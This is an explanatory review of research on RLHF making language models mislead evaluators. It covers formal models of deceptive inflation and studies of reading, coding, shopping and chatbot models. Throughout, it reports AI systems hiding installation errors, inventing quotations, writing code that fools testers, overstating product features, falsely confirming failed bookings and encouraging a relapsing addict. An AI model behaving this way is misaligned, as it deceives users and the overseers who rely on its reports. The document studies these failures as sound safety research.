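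Suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the assistant stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −4 − r. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of h, the apparent reward of the silent log is:

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A failure that appears in the log has a total of −4. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so the comparison depends only on failures. Hiding them earns a higher apparent reward when:

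1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the evaluator must be more than 83% sure that silence hides a failure before training favours the honest log. If r is 5, being more than 50% sure is enough. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants with different values of h and r, the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

With r at 1, a 50% chance of success and an evaluator who is 50% suspicious, hiding errors has an average apparent reward of 4.5 but a true average of 3. Logging them averages 3.5 on both measures. The gap of 1.5 for hiding comes entirely from overestimation, so this is deceptive inflation.

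Suspicious evaluators create a different problem, which is overjustification in the ordinary sense of the word. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of working. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a total of 1, since trying and logging any errors gives −2.5 on average. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the resulting silent log at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, below the −2.5 for trying. Training then favours attempting the installation and logging any errors, even though it will probably fail, because a visible failure shows that the assistant hid nothing.

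When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, the best policy is to stop, but ordinary RLHF does not produce that policy at any level of evaluator trust. It leads to hidden errors when trust is below the threshold and to attempts that are not worth making when trust is above it.

A second example reverses the meaning of an empty log. The assistant installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so an empty log means either that the installation worked or that the assistant never ran it. An evaluator who is 90% sure that an empty log means success rewards an assistant that skips the installation, because skipping always leaves the log empty, while trying might produce an error message. In the same way, the robot hand's pose reliably looks like success, while a real grasp might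 visibly fail. An evaluator who is only 10% sure that an empty log means success gets an assistant that prints a long confirmation the user does not want.

### Modelling what the evaluator believed

These failures arise because the training procedure assumes that evaluators saw everything. Developers could instead give it a model of what evaluators believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains the idea with the robot hand. If developers know that evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of grasping, not posing. The evaluators were wrong about what had happened, but their ratings still contained good information about what they wanted.

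Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose exact belief was given to the learning system. The extra penalty r was 1 throughout.

| Chance that the installation works | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Truly best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure it hides a failure | Install, log errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors |
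| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure it hides a failure | Do not install | Install, log errors | Do not install |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure NumPy is installed | Install, default log | Do not install | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure NumPy is installed | Install, default log | Install, long log | Install, default log |

Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four cases, and modelling the evaluator's belief restored the best policy in three. That result slightly overstates how well the method works, because the theory guaranteed that the system could recover the right reward only in the two NumPy cases. In both CUDA cases, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to identify the true reward, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second to luck. All ten training runs in each setting gave the same result, but the simulated evaluator followed the assumed formula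 exactly. The test therefore shows that the method can work under ideal conditions, but not how well it would work with people.

The CUDA failure comes from an ambiguity that unlimited feedback cannot remove, which the invented numbers for the robot hand make easy to see. Let a visible failure count as 0. However many ratings the system collects for the picture of a hand in front of an object, they reveal only a weighted average:

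0.9 × value of a grasp + 0.1 × value of a pose = 0.9

This equation holds if a grasp is worth 1 and a pose 0, but also if a grasp is worth 0 and a pose 9. Even a system with an exact model of the evaluators' belief could therefore adopt the second solution and keep posing.

Lang and colleagues prove the general rule that adding a pattern of values to the true reward leaves the evaluator's choices unchanged if the pattern averages to zero under each belief the evaluator might form. No learning procedure can therefore rule out the altered reward from those choices alone. In their notation, the remaining ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ. Here ker B contains the patterns that average to zero under every belief, and im Γ contains those that could arise by adding up rewards for individual moments, which is how the theory assumes true reward works. If the two share only zero, the choices determine the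 true reward up to a constant.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of those two kinds of success. They therefore fit a reward that greatly overvalues success with error messages switched off, and an assistant trained on that reward would switch them off. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which a reward that fits all the choices leads to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF, so modelling evaluators' beliefs can do harm if the system picks the wrong reward from those that fit.

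A different view of the same events can remove the ambiguity, even if it isn't conclusive. Suppose evaluators also rate clips from a second camera, whose picture leaves them only 20% sure of a grasp. This gives a second equation:

0.2 × value of a grasp + 0.8 × value of a pose = 0.2

Only a grasp worth 1 and a pose worth 0 satisfy both.

Assuming something about what evaluators care about also narrows the possibilities. In Lang and Forré's version of the theory, people think in terms of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand, instead of assigning probabilities to every detail of what happened. Each feature has a value, and the evaluator rates an attempt by the features it seems to have. If holding the ball is the only feature that matters, a pose must be worth the same as any other failure to hold it. We already know from visible failures that this value is 0, which rules out the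 answer in which a pose is worth 9. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears whenever evaluators' beliefs about the different things they see span, in the sense of linear algebra, all the combinations of features that can occur. But the list of features has to be right. If a user dislikes hidden errors, a list containing only "CUDA works" leaves out something the user cares about.

Their version also covers evaluators who see everything and still can't judge it. Someone may see every line of a mathematical proof and be unable to tell whether it is correct. Correctness is then a feature the person has to guess at, just as the robot hand's evaluators had to guess at depth.

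### Weak points in the theory

Knowing the evaluator's belief is the most demanding assumption. Real evaluators do not report a probability for every possible explanation of a clip, and their beliefs may differ. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the reward the system infers, but this holds only when no ambiguity remains. For open-ended work, the belief may be hard to estimate. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that modelling evaluators' beliefs requires either a known right answer for the task or beliefs that researchers can measure.

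Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down an evaluator's belief exactly, or even list all the features the evaluator uses. They show that a substitute is enough if it can represent every reward and every pattern of feedback that the true belief allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already encode many of the features people care about. The proposal is preliminary, and they report no experiment. It also doesn't fully answer the objection in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), since developers would still need a way to check that the substitute was good enough.

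The theory also keeps the evaluator's belief fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues show that if evaluators knew exactly what policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly, average apparent reward would equal average true reward. In the robot hand example, they would know that this robot always poses, and would rate the picture at 0. Real evaluators fall between these two cases, because they can learn about a trick, but usually only after the system has begun to use it and only if some other evidence exposes it.

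Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator, while companies employ many. For the robot hand this makes little difference. Everyone who watches through the same camera has reason to prefer the ambiguous picture to a visible failure, so the pose still rates higher when their ratings are pooled. Extra evaluators reduce random mistakes but don't add a second viewpoint. In the CUDA example, where the outcome depends on whether suspicion exceeds a threshold, a group with mixed views might produce a different result, which the theory does not cover.

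The environments are also tiny. The CUDA example has seven possible states and lasts three steps, so the learning system can find the exact policy with the highest apparent reward. Training a large model is a far less thorough search. It may stop before it finds an exploit, or settle on behaviour that maximises neither apparent nor true reward, and the theorem does not apply to such a policy. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the theory also counts only the value a user gets during the interaction, and not the consequences of decisions the user later makes based on a misleading answer.

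Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's evidence depends only on the state of the world, and not directly on what the system does or says. For chatbots, this may be the most important limitation of their analysis. They mention an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing, but they leave such cases out. The robot hand could influence evaluators only by where it moved, whereas someone judging a chatbot's answer often has little evidence besides what the chatbot wrote.

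## Language models that became more convincing but not more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes language models better at convincing people that wrong answers are correct. They used the term "unintended sophistry" for cases where a model becomes better at misleading evaluators although its developers did nothing to encourage it. Earlier researchers had usually produced misleading models on purpose, by instructing a model to deceive, training it to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, or building a reward that was easy to exploit. Those experiments could show how a misleading model behaves, but not whether ordinary RLHF would produce one.

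The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It reported that people accepted many more of the models' wrong answers after training, although the models had hardly improved at the tasks. In December 2025, three other researchers reported that the reading models had trained without the information they needed to answer correctly. The dispute is more about why these models misled people than whether they did.

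### Two tasks and three training rewards

The reading task used questions about passages from a dataset called QuALITY, which average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). From each question's four answer options, Wen and colleagues kept the right one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve puzzles from a benchmark called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle, of which there were 34 on average.

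Both policies began as open models with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The reading model was Llama 2 and the programming model was DeepSeek-Coder. After some training on worked examples, Wen and colleagues applied reinforcement learning with one of three training rewards:

- For reading, a general reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a request to two models and pick the better answer.
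- Also for reading, a task-specific reward model fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.
- For programming, a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

The rule replaced human ratings because there were too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly judged programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The correlation between true correctness and evaluators' verdicts was lower, at 0.49. So the rule approximated the evaluators' judgement fairly well, but the programming model was never trained on actual human ratings.

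To judge the reading answers, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question with the passage on screen. To judge the programs, they hired 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote. The researchers had already dropped 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers in a trial round for poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Each group judged the outputs of the original and the trained model on 250 questions, without knowing which model had written what, and nobody judged the same question twice.

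Most adults take about a quarter of an hour to read 3,700 words, but the readers had three minutes. They worked under a kind of partial observability, since they had all the evidence but only enough time to look at some of it.

### Approval rose, and so did mistakes

Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval.

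| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape language models, gives the change as a fall of 1.8 points. All three parts of the test for an appearance-over-substance exploit therefore came out positive. (The false positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong.)

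After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, even with the passage in front of them. Random guessing on a question with two options would be wrong 50% of the time.

The task-specific reward seems to have made evaluators worse at recognising both right and wrong answers, not just more generous. If about half of the answers were right both before and after training, which is close to what researchers measured for the general reward, the 6.0-point rise in approval and 15.6-point rise in errors imply that evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points and their acceptance of right ones fell by about 10. For the general reward, the same calculation gives a rise of about 17 points for wrong answers and almost no change for right ones.

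Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. In the reading task, they more often judged a wrong answer correct with 100% confidence. In programming, they more often did so with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard it is to be sure a program has no bugs. These confidence figures are rough, because the pay scheme for programming deliberately discouraged people from admitting doubt. An evaluator who had no idea whether a program was correct would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence, and $2 by choosing "unsure".

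### How the wrong answers got through

Both the original and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained models' inventions were more convincing. One question asked about redirecting money towards open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The original model argued for the wrong answer in general terms. The trained model argued for the same answer with quoted statistics on the billions that open access would add to national economies. Wen and colleagues class these quotations as fabricated. The evaluator accepted the trained model's answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

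Checking quotations against the passage did not always help evaluators spot wrong answers. One question asked whether the Belphins, beings in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both models wrongly chose aliens. The original model supported this with an irrelevant line, and the evaluator noticed. The trained model quoted lines that fitted its answer, and the evaluator thought it had supplied the evidence needed.

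The trained models' arguments were also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the mistake. After training, the arguments defended one option throughout, and their logical errors tended to occur among reasonable-looking steps. Evaluators were relying on signs of quality that usually accompany good work, such as consistency and relevant quotations, and the training had improved those signs without improving the choice of answer.

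Evaluators checking code tended to scan it for common mistakes and then try it on a few simple cases. One puzzle asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money could give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program contained a line that could look for a customer before the first one in the queue, and the evaluator caught it immediately. The trained model's program avoided that mistake and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote, but it was still wrong.

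The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators relied more on testing. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so it is not surprising that they passed simple tests written by people. But the reward was based on only a rough model of evaluators' habits, and the experiment showed that this was accurate enough to produce programs that misled real evaluators.

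### Checks on people and on the reward

A few easily misled evaluators could have produced averages like these, so Wen and colleagues looked at each evaluator separately. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The p-values, which measure how likely such increases would be by chance alone, were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming value is only just below the conventional limit of 0.05, as one might expect with ten evaluators.

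People still put effort into checking the trained model's work. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on the true reward, which the reading model received only for the right choice and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. The reading model learned nothing about writing explanations, so its arguments persuaded few people and evaluators often chose "unsure". On programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

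The starting models were the same, so the difference came from what the training rewarded. Wen and colleagues also took the rise in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. That inference is weaker, because code can successfully optimise a reward even when it gives the model the wrong text.

### A lie detector that found nothing

When a model argues for a wrong answer, its internal activity might still contain information that the answer is wrong. Researchers at Anthropic had built a detector, or probe, on this idea. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once followed by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the two recordings gave a direction, and they measured how far the activity behind other outputs lay along it. They tested the probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that several of them, with colleagues, had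 trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared. The probe's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, was 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wen and colleagues strengthened the method with a small neural network, searched for the best settings, and tested it on their own models. It still detected the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. They concluded that models deliberately built to deceive are a poor benchmark for methods meant to catch unintended sophistry.

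The failure has at least two possible explanations. The trained models might represent their errors in a form this probe cannot detect, in which case a better probe could work. Or there may have been no signal to detect. A sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, and the switch probably produces a strong internal signal. A model that writes every argument in the same assured style, right or wrong, has no such switch, and if it has no internal representation of the correct answer, a probe can't find a concealed one.

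### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on the study by using AI feedback, according to their article in ICLR Blogposts. They first reran the reading experiment with the general reward and reproduced the main pattern, in which the training reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter almost every time, answering A about 98% of the time in some runs and B about 98% of the time in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B on 88.5% of questions.

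A model that really read the passages would not do this. The cause was in the training code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the remaining text was enough to determine the answer. It judged the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full story, GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly, so it was competent at the task. The standard was strict because the shortened text had to settle the answer unambiguously. A model could still use hints in the text to do somewhat better than chance on the questions that didn't meet it.

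The reward model received even less information. It was given the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the story, so it could not tell real quotations from invented ones and could only learn which arguments sounded good. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. This is slightly overstated, because an appendix table lists what each model received, and the story is missing from the entries for the reading task. But the paper does not discuss the omission, and most readers would not have guessed it from a description of a "standard RLHF pipeline".

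Shortened inputs also affected the programming task, though less severely. Problem descriptions and programs could each be at most 384 tokens long. This limit cut off about 35% of the descriptions according to the critics' summary and about 30% according to their more detailed account. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit on programs encouraged dense code, since a long program risked being cut off and losing its reward. If so, part of the unreadability that misled evaluators came from a length limit rather than from pressure to please them. But they did not retrain the programming model. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their article on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect on the programming task.

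### What happened with the full story

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the reading experiment by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 cannot process texts that long, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. They also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, instead of answering first and arguing afterwards as the original had. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again to find out how much the missing text had mattered.

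| Run | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, answer first | Cut short for the policy, absent for the reward model | about 52% → about 50% |
| Repaired | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Complete for both | 49% → 72% |
| Story withheld again | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Cut short for the policy, absent for the reward model | little better than chance after training |

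The repaired run reverses the result about correctness. Trained on the same kind of general preference data, the model became much better at the task. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the story, and the effect is large, because without it the newer model learned very little. (Training curves in the same article show accuracy climbing from 36% to 70%. The low point on those curves comes partly from responses that ran out of space before giving an answer, so some of that climb reflects learning to finish in the required form.)

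The run without the story also complicates the critics' claim that the reward hacking in the original experiment was "entirely due to" the missing and shortened stories. When they put those two faults back, accuracy no longer fell, so there was no reward hacking by their definition, which requires the training reward to rise while accuracy falls. The newer model or the new prompts must have prevented the fall, but the critics did not test the two changes separately. The evidence better supports their more careful conclusion that the original result was fragile and might not carry over to other models or slightly more realistic prompts.

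Their definition is also narrower than the one that matters here, because an appearance-over-substance exploit doesn't require accuracy to fall. Accuracy fell by only about two points in the original run, to roughly the level of guessing, and ended slightly above that level in the run with the story withheld. In either run, a model that scored near chance while writing increasingly persuasive arguments would qualify. Only human evaluators could show whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not have any. They were also short of computing power, since each run with full stories occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days.

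For the same reason, the repaired run does not show that the remaining mistakes were easy to spot. A model with 72% accuracy still gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong. As the earlier reweighting example showed, training can raise accuracy and still make a larger share of the mistakes convincing.

Besides restoring the text, the new prompts describe an automatic check that compares every quotation with the story and marks it as verified or unverified, and they include an instruction not to trust unverified quotations. This directly guards against the invented evidence that had fooled the original evaluators, but it makes the comparison less clean because a typical chatbot's reward model has no such tool.

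### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The two groups discussed the problems before publication without agreeing, and *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend shortening the stories as common practice. They say that popular software for reinforcement learning cuts long inputs by default, and that the largest AI companies can afford to train on long texts but many others cannot.

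The researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate hurried evaluators. A person with only a few minutes cannot check every claim in an answer against a long story. They add that earlier experiments on overseeing AI systems also gave judges less information than the models they judged had.

The researchers distinguish between intending the reward to be flawed and intending the model to deceive people. The flaws were part of the design, but the researchers never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception directly. They now describe the work as a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology for a system created to study a problem under controlled conditions. They write that intent is a spectrum, but still regard their result as unintended sophistry.

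A reward model without the story differs in an important way from a hurried person, though the comparison has some force. Someone with three minutes can search the story for a suspicious quotation, so a policy that invents quotations risks being caught. There is no such risk when the reward model doesn't have the story. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier experiments had help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that confirmed whether quotations were real. Without the story or the help, the judge is weaker than in those experiments, and probably weaker than a hurried reader.

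Describing the study as a model organism also retreats from the paper's original claim. The paper had contrasted itself with work that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", and had presented its own finding as one that "naturally emerges". Readers took it that way. *The Policy Cliff*, for example, cites it as evidence that standard RLHF pipelines produce an illusion of better performance. A commenter on the LessWrong version argues that the finding has shrunk from a claim about RLHF in general to a claim about RLHF with faulty inputs. Faulty inputs do occur in practice, and nobody intended the deception, so the name "unintended sophistry" still fits. But the experiment can no longer establish how often this happens when developers set up the training properly.

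### Whether correct answers were attainable and rewarded

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on standards of evidence that Fluri also co-wrote, separates claims about what a model does, how this affects people, and why it happens. Wen and colleagues have good evidence for the effect on people. Evaluators with relevant experience and a financial incentive to be right accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models. The missing story does not weaken this evidence, because the evaluators had the story. The claim about causes is weak. Wen and colleagues attribute the effect to ordinary RLHF, but their training departed from ordinary practice in a way that plausibly produced it.

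Training can favour correct answers over polished errors only if the policy sometimes produces correct answers and the reward ranks them higher. In the reading task, both conditions were largely unmet, because the policy usually lacked the text it needed and the reward model had no text to check answers against. Almost the only thing training could improve was persuasiveness. Later work shows that models tend to invent claims when training rewards only persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports on models that earned reward only for changing a simulated listener's mind. Against a stubborn listener, they went from about one invented claim per game to more than six within 100 training steps.

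This account does not quite explain why the reading model's correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness. The model must have been able to find some correct answers. The improvement may have come from the minority of questions that could be answered from the shortened text, or from hints in the wording of the options, but the paper does not describe that run in enough detail to tell which. Either way, the result suggests that the reward model's inability to tell which answers were correct mattered as well as the policy's.

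The programming result is harder to dismiss. Most problem descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues measured the released starting model at 35% accuracy, so correct programs were attainable. A correct program was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, but a program that passed only those two received the same reward. The reward therefore didn't favor correct programs, and passing two tests is easier than passing 34. This problem is common in software because nobody can write a test for everything.

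Weak tests do not always have this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 Python problems, five times with about three lenient tests per problem and five times with about 105 different, stricter ones. On new problems, the model trained with the stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead. The lenient tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests and found that nearly half were wrong, while in many other cases the stricter tests were at fault or the audit was inconclusive. But such programs appeared from the first steps, their share did not grow over 400 steps, and the model had written the same wrong programs before training began.

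Zhang's evidence therefore suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for new ones. The experiment is not a replication, because the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the problems were easier than those in APPS, and no people judged the programs. But it weakens the assumption that a model will learn to exploit any gap in the tests. Wen and colleagues may have seen a stronger effect because they used a larger model on harder problems, because they chose the two simplest tests out of dozens, or because of the length limits.

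Making correct answers attainable and rewarding them may also not be enough over a long training run. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a policy trained on mathematics with an AI model as judge. The policy could solve many of the problems, and its accuracy improved for a time. As training continued, it learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell well below its peak. The reweighting example with a 90% approval rate for polished errors followed the same course. Chandna and colleagues' repaired run ended after 536 training steps with accuracy at its new high, so it doesn't show what would have happened with more training.

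No one seems to have published a replication with human evaluators since. A direct test would train the same model twice on the reading task, with and without the full story, and have people judge both versions under the original time limits. If the false positive rate rose only in the version without the story, the missing text would explain the original result. If it rose in both, RLHF would be making wrong answers more convincing even as it made right answers more common.

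## What other experiments find when models are trained on ratings

Two experiments on other tasks are the closest to the disputed reading experiment. In both, the model had the facts it needed to answer honestly, so missing text cannot explain what it learned. The main weakness of both experiments is that other AI models supplied the ratings.

### Hired raters and ordinary users

Annotator feedback comes from people a company hires to judge outputs, usually by written guidelines. User feedback comes from the people using the product, who may leave a thumbs-up, an emoji or nothing at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users want. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2025) points out that user feedback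 costs companies nothing to collect and that pleasing users is good for business.

Annotators and users reward different behaviour. An annotator has little reason to care which answer is right, but a user may badly want to hear that a risky plan is a good one, and will usually rate the advice long before finding out how the plan turns out. Williams and colleagues add that a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so training can only favour tricks that work on annotators in general. If a chatbot stores notes about its users, training can also favour telling different people different things.

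Meta tested training its own chatbot on user feedback. Han and colleagues built a reward model to predict whether a user would mark a response with a heart, which users did for about one message in a thousand. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot. They rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, based on annotators' judgements, and rewarded two for predicted hearts as well, with a small weight in one and a larger weight in the other. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

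The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. Users often left hearts when ending a friendly conversation, and when training pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But the developers had not trained any of those versions to score well on it.

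These results come from real users, which is rare, but they don't show that anyone was misled. A user may leave a heart because a reply was kind, without any false belief about its quality. The helpfulness score is a reward model's prediction, so nobody measured whether the answers became less accurate. The same caution applies to the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

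### A shopping assistant that overstated its products

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy directly. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. In the main test, a customer chooses between three products and can see only the prices. The assistant has a list of eight features for each product, with some marked as not specified. The customer has one firm requirement and asks which products meet it.

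The models were small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, trained on ratings that simulated customers gave before finding out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues took the trained models from their earlier paper *RLHS*, in which a larger Llama model played the customer and picked the conversation it preferred. To check the simulation, the researchers gave each of ten training scenarios to 30 people, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people would have rewarded much the same behaviour.

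After training, more than 80% of responses received the top rating. Liang and colleagues call this a 48% increase, which implies a starting point of about 32% if they mean percentage points and about 54% if they mean a relative rise. They also report increases in four kinds of misleading language, again without specifying which kind of percentage they mean:

| Kind of language | Shopping | 100 other assistant roles | Political questions |
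|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent wording with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering: true statements that mislead by leaving things out | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words: vague wording that avoids a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims: confident statements without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The increases are smaller outside shopping, probably because the models were trained only on shopping. An AI model assigned the labels, which are hard to apply. When ten people judged the same response, they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. The AI's label matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the kind of language.

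A simpler measure gives firmer evidence. Liang and colleagues looked at what the assistant claimed about the cheapest product in 3,600 scenarios, divided equally between products that had the required feature, products that lacked it and products for which the list did not specify it. For the Llama 3 model, the share of responses claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows:

| What the assistant's list showed | Before training | After training |
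|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Averaged over the three groups, the share of responses that matched the list fell from about 71% to 44%. The Llama 2 model changed in much the same way.

In one example, the customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. Before training, the model correctly named the two products that had one and recommended the cheaper one, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model whose filter type was unspecified, calling it the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement". It mentioned the $302 model only as a more expensive alternative, without saying that it definitely had the filter.

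The models could apparently still draw on the correct information. Liang and colleagues asked them directly whether a product had the feature and compared the answers with what they had told customers. They summarise the difference in a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement when asked directly and whether it makes that statement to a customer. An index of 0 means that the model's claims closely track those probabilities, and 1 means that they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. The measure is rough because the direct question allowed only yes or no, and neither answer is right when the list does not specify the feature.

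*RLHS* also tested 200 real people, who each shopped with the help of one of two trained models, so about 100 used the one trained on immediate ratings. That model's average rating was 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation, and fell to 2.65 once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

The researchers scored each outcome as −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. These shoppers averaged −0.16, so they would have done better on average by buying nothing. The assistant clearly misled people, but nobody in this test used the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from training. The other group used a model trained on feedback given after the outcome was known. Their average outcome was 0.43, but their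 initial rating of 3.69 was almost the same as the first group's, so immediate ratings barely distinguished the helpful assistant from the harmful one.

The evidence that training caused the problem comes from simulated shoppers. With one training method, the Llama 2 model's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average outcome fell to −0.71. This meets the test for an appearance-over-substance exploit. The simulated shoppers were easy to mislead because they could learn about product features only from the assistant, whereas real shoppers can often read the product page.

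### Harmful advice for the users who reward it

Customers in the shopping experiment all wanted a suitable product. Williams and colleagues asked what happens when some users approve of answers that harm them. They trained a Llama 3 chatbot that already had safety training, again using AI models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they took the highest-rated sixteenth as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, to imitate a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The conversations covered four situations:

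- A user in a therapy-like conversation wants support for a harmful habit.
- A user wants to book something, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot receives the error message.
- A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication.
- A user asks a political question that reveals their own view.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot produced extreme versions of whatever its users rewarded. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction to take "a small hit" before a critic's visit, and it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of medication would probably make little difference. In the booking conversations, it said failed reservations had succeeded.

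The false bookings are the clearest case of looking right instead of being right, since users approve only because they believe the table or ticket exists. The false bookings closely resemble the theoretical example in which an assistant hides installation errors from the log. The therapy conversations are closer to flattery, because a user who wants permission to relapse may give a high rating simply for getting it.

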